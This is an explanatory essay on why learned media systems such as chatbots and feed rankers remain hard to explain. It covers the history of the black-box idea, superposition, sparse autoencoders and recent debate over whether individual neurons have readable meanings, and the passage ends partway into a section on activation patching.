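# The Black-Box Problem in Intelligent Media: Why Learned Systems and Their Behaviour with Users Remain Unexplained

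## What intelligent media are and what it means to call them a black box

Intelligent media are media in which a learned model selects, arranges or produces content in response to the people who use them. In a social network feed, for example, a model selects and orders the posts. Chatbots, image generators and most search tools are also intelligent media. Printed newspapers and websites that list their articles by date are not, because an editor or a fixed rule determines what every reader sees.

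A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. The companies that run intelligent media know how they fitted those numbers and can read all of them. The black-box problem is that they still cannot fully explain why a model produced a given output, or why the model and its users together behave as they do.

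An essay in Eurozine on incomprehensible software describes a Twitter bot that its author wrote in 2008. The bot followed its followers back unless they looked like spammers. It checked such things as whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link and whether the account's description included words like "free" or "bargain". It added a point for each yes, subtracted one for each no, and treated an account with three points as a spammer. Anyone the bot didn't follow back could, in principle, have learned exactly why. With machine learning, the programmer may still list features that could matter, but the system learns how much each one counts by trial and error on known examples. The large networks behind current chatbots learn the features as well.

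### Operating a product and operating a world

The Fudan University media scholar Sun Wei (2026), in *论智能媒介的生成性* ("On the Generativity of Intelligent Media"), tries to explain what is new about such media by joining two senses of "generative". The first is the everyday sense, in which a system produces a finished text or picture. The second is "becoming", which Sun takes from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and uses for a process in which the system, its users and their surroundings keep changing. Sun connects the two through "operation", which happens at two scales. At the small scale, a person operates a product, say by typing a request into a chatbot. At the large scale, the whole world becomes a system that intelligent media operate.

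Recent cases make that second claim more plausible. On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, the company behind the Doubao chatbot, released a phone with an assistant that can move between apps by itself. If a user asks it to find a present for a child and put it in the shopping basket, the assistant does so using stored data about the child's age and interests. WeChat, Taobao and Pinduoduo, three of China's largest platforms, promptly resisted it. Sun sees the dispute as being about who controls the user's data and the point of entry to everything else. Sun also thinks the first question about a medium is shifting from whether what it shows is true to whether it can get things done. In this usage, self-driving cars and city traffic systems also count as intelligent media, so the term covers much more than feeds and chatbots.

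The two scales require different explanations. An investigator has to understand a computation to explain one chatbot reply. Even perfect knowledge of the model inside the ByteDance phone would not explain what happened around the phone, because the shops, the rival platforms and the user all adjusted to one another.

Sun urges media scholars to study intelligent media at the technical level but says little about the computation itself. In Sun's description, the system has a pretrained model, a database and an inference framework, and a prompt sets off a sequence of input, computation and output. The system retrieves matching modules and assembles them according to preset protocols. This is a fair description of a phone assistant calling up apps. It seems wrong for the neural network at the centre, which has no labelled modules to retrieve and follows no protocol that specifies what to write.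 Sun uses "computation" for the part that nobody can yet explain well.

### From text to a probability

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word, and a fragment need not mean anything. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

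The model then replaces each token number with a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which lets each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward layer, which then transforms each vector separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

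Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input, and they differ from one input to the next. The parameters, also known as weights, are the numbers fitted during training that govern this arithmetic. They do not change after training and are the same for everyone who uses that version of the model.

At the end a last layer turns the final vector into one score, *z*, for each token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

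*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

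The parameters start as more or less random values, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds in text whose next token it already knows and computes a loss, normally −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the correct token in the toy example was the second, which had a probability of 24 per cent, the loss is about 1.41. At 90 per cent it would have been 0.11. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a slight change to each parameter would lower the loss, and shifts all of them a little that way. It repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Nobody decides at any stage what a particular parameter is for.

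Companies then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human raters' preferences between outputs. For so-called reasoning models, they also reward long runs of intermediate tokens that lead to correct answers. These later stages change what the model tends to write, sometimes drastically. They use the same kind of small numerical adjustment as the first stage, so they don't leave a written rationale either.

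### From posts to a score

A feed ranker has a different job and much the same anatomy. The platform first gathers candidate posts, perhaps from accounts the user follows and from others that resemble them. For each candidate, a learned model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, watch it to the end or hide it. Staff choose a multiplier for each of these actions. The ranker multiplies, adds and sorts:

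score = Σₐ *m*ₐ × P(action *a*, given this user and this post)

Suppose the multiplier is 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. Post A has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Post B has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Post A ranks first, even though the user is half as likely to like it. If the staff cut the multiplier for replies to 5, Post A scores 0.20 and Post B scores 0.225, so Post B ranks first.

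Part of a ranker is therefore fully understandable, because somebody chose the 10 and could explain or change it. The 2 per cent, which no member of staff chose, came from a network that the platform fitted to records of what users did with earlier posts, by reducing the gap between predicted and actual behaviour. Those records are unusual evidence because users can only react to posts that an earlier version of the ranker showed them.

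### From the sealed box to the open one

The phrase "black box" goes back to engineers who worked with physical sealed units. An electrical engineer would apply voltages to some of a unit's terminals, observe the others and try to work out what was inside. Sometimes this was urgent, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight broke and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth sending back for repair. The "black" may come from the black-speckled cases that held amplifiers and filters at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory during the Second World War.

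In the 1950s and 1960s the idea of the black box moved into cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) recounts how cyberneticians took the idea from electronic engineers and applied it to systems as different as human brains and "white boxes", machines that might replicate what a black box did. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the idea its strictest form in 1956. In his version, an experimenter keeps a dated record of the box's inputs and outputs, and can learn only what can be obtained by rearranging that record.

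A record of inputs and outputs does not determine the mechanism, because many different mechanisms would produce the same record. In *Behind the Curtain*, the cybernetician Glanville (1997) describes a box that turns 1 into 3, 3 into 5 and 5 into 7. "Add two" fits these results, but the rule belongs to the observer, and the next output could break it. Glanville concludes that the mechanism is always a fiction of the observer's, and that explanation arises in the exchange between the person and the box. This is hard to fault for a sealed box. It is much less convincing for a neural network, where an investigator can alter an activation, see what happens to the output, and so find out that a favoured explanation of the mechanism is wrong.

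By Ashby's standard, a language model is hardly a black box to the people who built it. Ashby held that anyone who knew every part of a system and every connection between the parts could predict the whole. The builders of a language model know all of this, and they can obtain its output for any input by running the program (given the same random choices). But they lack a description of the model short enough for a person to think with. Calling it a black box now means that people can inspect its contents but cannot understand them.

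An essay in Eurozine traces complaints about unintelligible software back to the 1960s. Stanisław Lem predicted in 1964 that cybernetics would yield devices whose structure nobody understood. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, observed in 1967 that several people could write a program together without any of them grasping the whole. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter to "incomprehensible programs", and he later cited the example of Globus, a simulation of the world economy in some ten thousand lines of code. The essay also quotes Chris Volinsky, whose team had worked on the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. The final system combined more than 800 models, and Volinsky said there was "no way to comprehend that fully".

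Software could be opaque even before neural networks, but for a different reason. The programs Weizenbaum described became unintelligible because their programmers moved on and the reasons for their decisions were lost. There had once been a reason for each line, and better documentation would have preserved it. The parameters of a learned model never had reasons of that sort, so documentation can preserve only the training procedure.

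Social scientists, meanwhile, used the phrase critically. *Unknowing Algorithms* recalls that the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina complained in 1982 that the making of scientific knowledge was still a black box to those who studied science. It also recalls that Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described money, authority and confidence as ways of putting some knowledge beyond question. In this sense, people make a black box by treating a question as settled. Smith (2016), in *Against The Black Box*, applies this idea to consumer gadgets and government surveillance and treats the box as a tool of power.

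A more recent objection is that the black-box metaphor misdescribes algorithms altogether. Longo (2025), in *How Do Social Media Algorithms Appear?*, argues that a social media algorithm unfolds over time through use and is not a self-contained object hidden behind the scenes. In this account, people first experience the algorithm as a feeling about their feed, later form theories of how it works, and come to understand themselves partly through it. Leerssen (2024), in *Outside the Black Box*, reports a related objection from science and technology studies that "opening" a platform may be neither feasible nor meaningful if its behaviour depends on shifting social and technical circumstances.

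Ashby's method can account for some of this. A pendulum at 10 degrees may be at −24 degrees a quarter of a second later, or at 3 degrees, so its motion looks lawless to an observer who records only the angle. Once the observer also records the speed, the contradiction disappears. Ashby concluded that a system is a list of variables, which the investigator may extend. Similarly, a feed that looks erratic when one studies only the posts may look orderly once the list includes what the user did last week. Longo's point about self-understanding still stands, because it concerns what the algorithm is like for the person scrolling, which no inspection of a network would settle. But between updates the server holds a fixed set of parameters, and it is reasonable to ask why they produce a given score, however the feed feels to its users.

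### What publishing the weights would change

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company hides its system to protect its business or to keep people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code. The third is the scale and form of learned computation, which works across many dimensions at once and does not match the way people reason.

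If a company publishes every parameter of its chatbot, the model is no longer secret, though the training data may stay private. A user who downloads the file finds billions of decimals. After two years of studying machine learning, the user has the expertise to recognise them as parts of attention and feed-forward layers, run the model at home and reproduce any reply step by step. The user still has roughly the same difficulty as the company's own engineers in explaining why the model wrote one sentence and not another. According to Keller and Eisenmann, automatic tuning of billions of parameters obscures both the purpose of the individual parameter and the procedure by which the network reaches its decisions.

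Publication is still useful because it lets outsiders experiment on the inside of the model, which Ashby's engineer could never do with the bomb-sight. Most attempts to get past the last kind of opacity depend on this kind of access. But a company that hands over the numbers under a disclosure law still cannot explain the model, because nobody understands it.

For feeds the balance is somewhat different, because so much that outsiders want to know, such as the multipliers, is intelligible and merely withheld.

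### What there is to explain

People who ask for an explanation of an AI system often want different things. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

Someone responsible for the product may only want to predict how often it will make a particular mistake, and with what wording. Behavioural testing can answer that without anyone looking inside. Engineers have long relied on such testing where lives are at stake, as in aircraft, whose electronics are too complex for anyone to understand completely in a reasonable time. According to the Eurozine essay, separate teams write different software for the same safety-critical job, the systems must agree in tests, and when one of three gives a deviant result, the result from the other two is used.

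The user who got the wrong answer may want to know what in the question or the activations put "Sydney" ahead of "Canberra" this time. A good explanation names something that would have changed the output if it had been different. The explanation might apply only to this reply.

A researcher may want to know the algorithm, meaning the general procedure the network uses to answer questions about capitals. It might look up the country and then the city, or it might favour whichever city most often appears near the country's name. A researcher may also ask why training produced that procedure and not a better one. Knowing the procedure does not answer this question, which is about the data, the loss and the order of events during training.

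In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that understanding an information-processing system takes three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and procedure, and the implementational level covers its physical machinery. Language models show abilities that nobody could predict from their objective, data and architecture, although, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, all three levels seem to be known already. The chips consist of logic gates, the software specifies the matrix multiplications, and the designers wrote the training objective.

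The puzzle becomes easier once we specify what each piece of knowledge describes. The matrix multiplications have the same form whether the model writes "Sydney" or "Canberra", so they cannot by themselves be the procedure that distinguishes the two. They are closer to a programming language, and training produces a program in that language. The objective does not specify the procedure either. Sun, like many others, describes a language model as stringing words together according to how likely they are to occur together. That is a reasonable summary of what training rewards, but a network could earn the reward on a page of sums by memorising common sums or by adding, and the objective does not determine which. The algorithmic level, which looked like the best documented of the three, is therefore mostly unknown. Marr's scheme also leaves out the question of how a system came to be, which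 matters more for one that was trained recently and will be trained again.

Ashby advised anyone studying a system too large to follow in detail to decide what they want to know about it. A full account of what a cluster of 20,000 stars will do would fill volumes of tables that no one would read, and an astronomer probably only wants to know whether the cluster will contract to a ball or spread into a disc. Similarly, a complete trace of a network's arithmetic is available but nearly useless, so researchers need to find a coarser description that answers their question. The parts of that description have to stand for something, but the numbers inside a network come without labels.

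## Do the parts of a trained network have readable meanings?

Researchers have to supply the labels themselves, and the obvious things to label are the neurons. In a language model, the neurons are in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from a token's current vector. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to that vector. Understanding a neuron therefore means finding out when it is active and what it adds. Researchers usually label a neuron by running a large collection of texts or images through the network, finding those that activate the neuron most, and looking for something they have in common.

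Some parts of a trained network have very clear meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people who examined text-processing networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length. These neurons formed during training without anyone specifying them.

### The neuron for cats and cars

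Some neurons had top examples that seemed to have nothing in common. The most famous one, in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it appears to have several unrelated meanings. Polysemantic neurons make a network's outputs harder to explain. If this neuron is strongly active and the network labels a picture "tabby", the neuron may have responded to the cat or to a car parked behind it. Labelling the neuron "cat or car" is accurate, but it doesn't help determine which of the two activated it.

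Language models looked harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata recalls two poor results from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that disputes the usual reading of such results. Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI in which one language model wrote short descriptions of the neurons in another. Each description was scored by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. On the most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older model, counted as interpretable. At Anthropic, a rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum score of 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

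### Three features in two dimensions

Most of the field came to explain such neurons by superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. There can be only as many mutually perpendicular directions as there are neurons, so some of the features' directions have to overlap, and activity along one affects the readings of others.

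Two neurons and three features are enough to show how this could work. Let each neuron hold one coordinate, and let the features be unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

*v*₁ = (1, 0)  *v*₂ = (−½, √3/2)  *v*₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores the active features by adding their vectors. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product of a unit vector with itself is 1, and with a unit vector 120 degrees away it is cos 120°, or −0.5.

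| Active features | Stored vector | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After a threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the leakage is all negative, and a threshold that turns negative numbers into zero removes it, so two neurons carry three features without error. When two are active, both come out at half strength, which can't be distinguished in a later layer from two features that are only faintly present. When all three are active, they cancel out and the information is lost.

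The scheme therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more are active together on about 1 per cent of the inputs that activate any of them. If each is active half the time, that share is 57 per cent. Most things a language model has to represent are rare, since few sentences concern Canberra or bomb-sights. The scheme also works much better with more dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a dot product of around 0.03 in size, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that can fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

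The same toy network shows why single neurons would look confusing. The first neuron goes to 1 for feature 1 and to −0.5 for each of the others, so a researcher who studies that neuron alone will find it responding to three unrelated things. The features are tidy in this example, but individual neurons are the wrong axes for finding them.

Polysemanticity is something people observe in networks, and superposition is one of several possible explanations for it. For example, a network that has to multiply *x* by *y* can use the identity *xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, with some neurons responding to the sum and some to the difference. Someone looking at examples would find neurons that become active when either quantity is large, and might call them polysemantic, although the network has not packed in extra features. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single concept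 that the researcher does not have. The explanation matters in practice because, if superposition is the right one, researchers have to untangle the network before they can study it.

### Untangling with a second network

The standard tool for untangling is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector *x* and turns it into a much longer list *f* of candidate features, then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

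*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)  *x̂* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*

ReLU is the threshold at zero from the toy example, and training fits the matrices *W*ₑ and *W*ₔ and the offsets *b* and *c*. The columns of *W*ₔ are the dictionary: one direction for each candidate feature, usually fixed at unit length. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all active entries and multiplies the sum by λ. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries. In the toy network, a dictionary that contained *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ would rebuild the vector (1, 0) from one entry with no error, and a researcher could label the three entries and ignore the two neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied the method to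 models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

The method has well-documented weaknesses, and the penalty itself causes one of them. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "lion" by perpendicular directions, both active at strength 1 whenever a text mentions a lion. A dictionary with one entry for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. But if the lion entry points halfway between the two directions, that entry alone can rebuild the vector at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training pushes the "animal" entry to stay inactive on lions, which researchers call absorption. Someone who used the "animal" entry to find every mention of an animal would miss the lions, and the entry's top examples would not reveal the omission.

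A related fault is splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one entry into several. A single entry for animals may become separate entries for pets, livestock and zoo animals, and a still larger dictionary may divide the pets. No dictionary size is obviously correct, so the list of a model's "features" depends partly on the size the researcher chose. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that splitting and absorption leave the learned features polysemantic, which was the original complaint against neurons.

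Two autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different dictionaries if they start from different random values. Barez and colleagues list this instability as a failure, along with dead entries and duplicates. If an entry appears in one run and not in the next, it's hard to argue that the model itself uses it.

Autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with the best available reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had tended to report the damage as a small rise in loss, but a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is equivalent to losing far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this seemed true, though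 the conversion into computing power is hard to do properly, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a sanity check on a common automatic test of whether features are interpretable. The researchers took language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made versions with random parameters, which had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on both kinds of model and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model then described each feature and used the description to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in a text. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, particularly at the larger sizes.

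Their measurements suggest why. Entries from the random networks tended to respond to one particular token, and "responds to the word *river*" describes such an entry very well. In the trained networks, entries became less tied to single tokens in the later layers. The automatic score measures how easy an entry is to describe, not whether the network learned it. Heap and colleagues still think some features plainly come from learned computation, but that the average score can't identify them.

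*Methodological disaster zone*, a post on Stanford researcher Chris Potts's blog, complains that training sparse autoencoders is more art than science, and that they do worse than simple baselines on a benchmark called AxBench. These criticisms don't refute superposition, since a network could still store features in superposition even if sparse autoencoders are poor at separating them. But they did make people more willing to ask whether superposition occurs.

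### Cammarata's change of mind

Cammarata had helped to establish the old view. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1 and found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In this circuit, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons, which they took to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Cammarata publicly challenged that view on 15 October 2026. Cammarata now claims that later neurons don't read that combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing the car feature there. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

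The cat-and-car neuron has also been reinterpreted. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America digest of MIT Technology Review's report of 19 October, it responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron has a single meaning, though a rather coarse one. An investigator who sees it active still can't tell whether the picture contains a cat or a car without checking other neurons.

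The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata now attributes to weak inspection tools and to flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. In the retrained network, Cammarata judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. If networks fold unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, as one of the two theories holds, the small versions should have been full of neurons that mix unrelated features. Cammarata reports that they instead had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger version had one for each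 kind.

InceptionV1 only sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, though, and a language model has to represent far more, so the claim about text needs its own evidence.

Cammarata studies the neurons of language models directly by reading the passages that activate them, tracing their inputs and outputs, and watching them develop during training. To Cammarata, most of what still looks polysemantic seems to follow a motif called recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots from its original job. The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote before watching neurons grow during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its later meaning grew out of its earlier one.

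Cammarata reports results from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from China. A neuron's activation in such models can be positive or negative, and the audits count each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

Cammarata qualifies these figures at length. The share depends on how weak an activation must be for the audit to ignore it, how deep the layer is, and what counts as "one thing", for example whether an idiom and its equivalent in another language count together. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The auditing tool made mistakes too. For example, it reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at preceding text, when the neuron was often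 detecting that the word "boat" came next. In samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of strong activations were free of arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and included a single score mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

The toy network shows how much the counting rules can affect the result. Its second neuron goes to 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3, so each pole responds to one feature. The first neuron's positive pole responds only to feature 1, but its negative pole responds to features 2 and 3. Three of the four poles are therefore clean, even though the network uses superposition by construction. If the audit ignores activations smaller than 0.8, the fourth pole is excluded and the score rises to 100 per cent. A high share of clean poles is therefore weaker evidence against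 superposition than it seems. What the weak activations have in common is better evidence. Under superposition they should be unrelated, but Cammarata reports related ones, like the steam engines.

### Who gains, and who objected

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, so it benefits if people believe that networks are understandable, though it has less at stake in neurons specifically. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a venture-capital firm's interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, credited the company with breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Don't Fight Backprop*, two Goodfire researchers described a move from autoencoders to the geometry of a model's internal space. The company has remained optimistic even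 as its preferred unit of analysis has changed, which is a reason to want outside replication. However, Cammarata is withdrawing evidence that made Cammarata's own reputation, which people rarely do to promote a product.

One researcher called the roughly 26,000-word essay the most important AI paper of the year. Others were much less enthusiastic, according to *Media Monitor*. Potts said that it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update on the overall state of interpretability. Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK.

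Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons whose main job somebody can state. Hilton's is the share of the model's working that anyone can explain. There is no agreed unit for that, but a list of neuron labels plainly covers little of it. A person could know what every word in a contract means without knowing what the contract commits them to. Cammarata conceded part of this to MIT Technology Review, saying that the news is not a full solution and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

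Potts's charge of a hunch was fair in October, when the technical results were still to come.

### Measurements on current models

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on 10 November 2026 by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model: its feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent.

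Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by the computation they took part in. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. The exceptions can be odd. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for "tornado", which has the same ending. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and a judge model used only the descriptions to make predictions. The judge distinguished passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate Colorado passages from random ones, and the experiment by Heap and colleagues shows that easy tests can mislead. The other two results are harder to dismiss. When the team switched a neuron off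 and substituted activations predicted from its description, they undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage, at least where activations were high. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were wrong.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an outside check, appeared on the forum LessWrong within three weeks. It kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within that limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire model also looks less sparse when the count includes an expert that is always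 on, which the companion paper had left untouched. Under Goodfire's rule, the model then keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons, while the paper's figure implies 7.8 per cent. These results concern only sparsity, but the group has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim.

Earlier pessimism about whether neurons have readable meanings may have come partly from measuring in the wrong place. Arora and colleagues tested how many parts of Llama 3.1 8B are enough for it to choose correctly between "is" and "are" when everything else is held at its average value. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each feed-forward layer, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, they needed about a hundredth as many parts. With a better method of estimating each part's effect, around 200 neurons gave nearly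 perfect results, as good as autoencoder features. They suspect this is because the layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately, which favors alignment between features and individual neurons during training, while nothing favors such alignment after the mixing.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output. In a version of the same Llama model, one neuron responds to text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also to text about the evangelist John. In both cases it contributes "John" to the output, although its inputs look as unrelated as those of the cat-and-car neuron. An automatic description based on when the neuron was active did not include the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of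 the time or less. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it counts as support from outside Goodfire.

### Where superposition may survive

Even if neurons are mostly readable, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its results. The sizes make this plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, and about 459,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) add to it, so their outputs can't all be perpendicular. If a large share of these neurons mean different things, the vector has to carry overlapping features, much as in the toy example. Linsefors argues that the need for compression is much greater in the residual stream than in the neurons, and that superposition in the neurons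 as well would create too much interference noise.

Autoencoders and the toy example both assume that a feature is a direction, and that going further along it means more of the same thing. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when summed, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors for the purpose, so they don't show that models ordinarily store concepts this way, but they do show that a label on a direction may be right at one strength and wrong at another. The same may be true of a label on a neuron, since a neuron's output is also a fixed direction at varying strength.

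Older evidence also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. The neurons gave less complete explanations and were harder to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, has the faults of an old architecture. That may well be right, but nobody has shown it for AlexNet.

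### What a labelled neuron would explain

Neuron labels already have some uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples. Using the neurons to steer models worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model by further training.

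Prediction in unfamiliar situations is harder. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's work but recalls that people first wanted to look inside models to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A neuron's label summarises its activity on the texts that the researchers happened to use, so it may fail on the unusual inputs that lead to harmful behaviour.

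Labels for neurons also leave out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They don't explain why training produced a neuron with a particular function, although Cammarata's observations of neurons as they develop begin to address this. All the evidence so far comes from image and language models. A feed ranker learns from records of what people tapped and watched, and some of its neurons may respond to habits that no one has a word for.

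For the chatbot that named Sydney as the capital of Australia, good labels would let an engineer list which neurons were active just before the mistake, perhaps those for Australian places, capital cities and famous harbours. That is far more than anyone could have said in 2023. But if the chatbot needed as many neurons as the largest Gemma 3 model, a 300-token reply would involve about 86 million activations, and the labels alone would not show which of them put "Sydney" ahead of "Canberra".

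## Tracing how a network gets from input to output

Researchers can learn which activations make one answer more likely than another by changing some of them and running the model again. Most of what they know about the steps inside a language model depends on some version of this method, called activation patching.

### Changing one activation

A capable language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the same sentence about Oakland with "Sacramento". To patch an activation, a researcher runs the Oakland prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the Dallas prompt, replaces one activation (or one token's whole vector) partway through with the saved Oakland value, and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

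The result is a measurement of how far the answer moved, often using the gap between the scores of the two candidate tokens:

*m* = *z*(Austin) − *z*(Sacramento)

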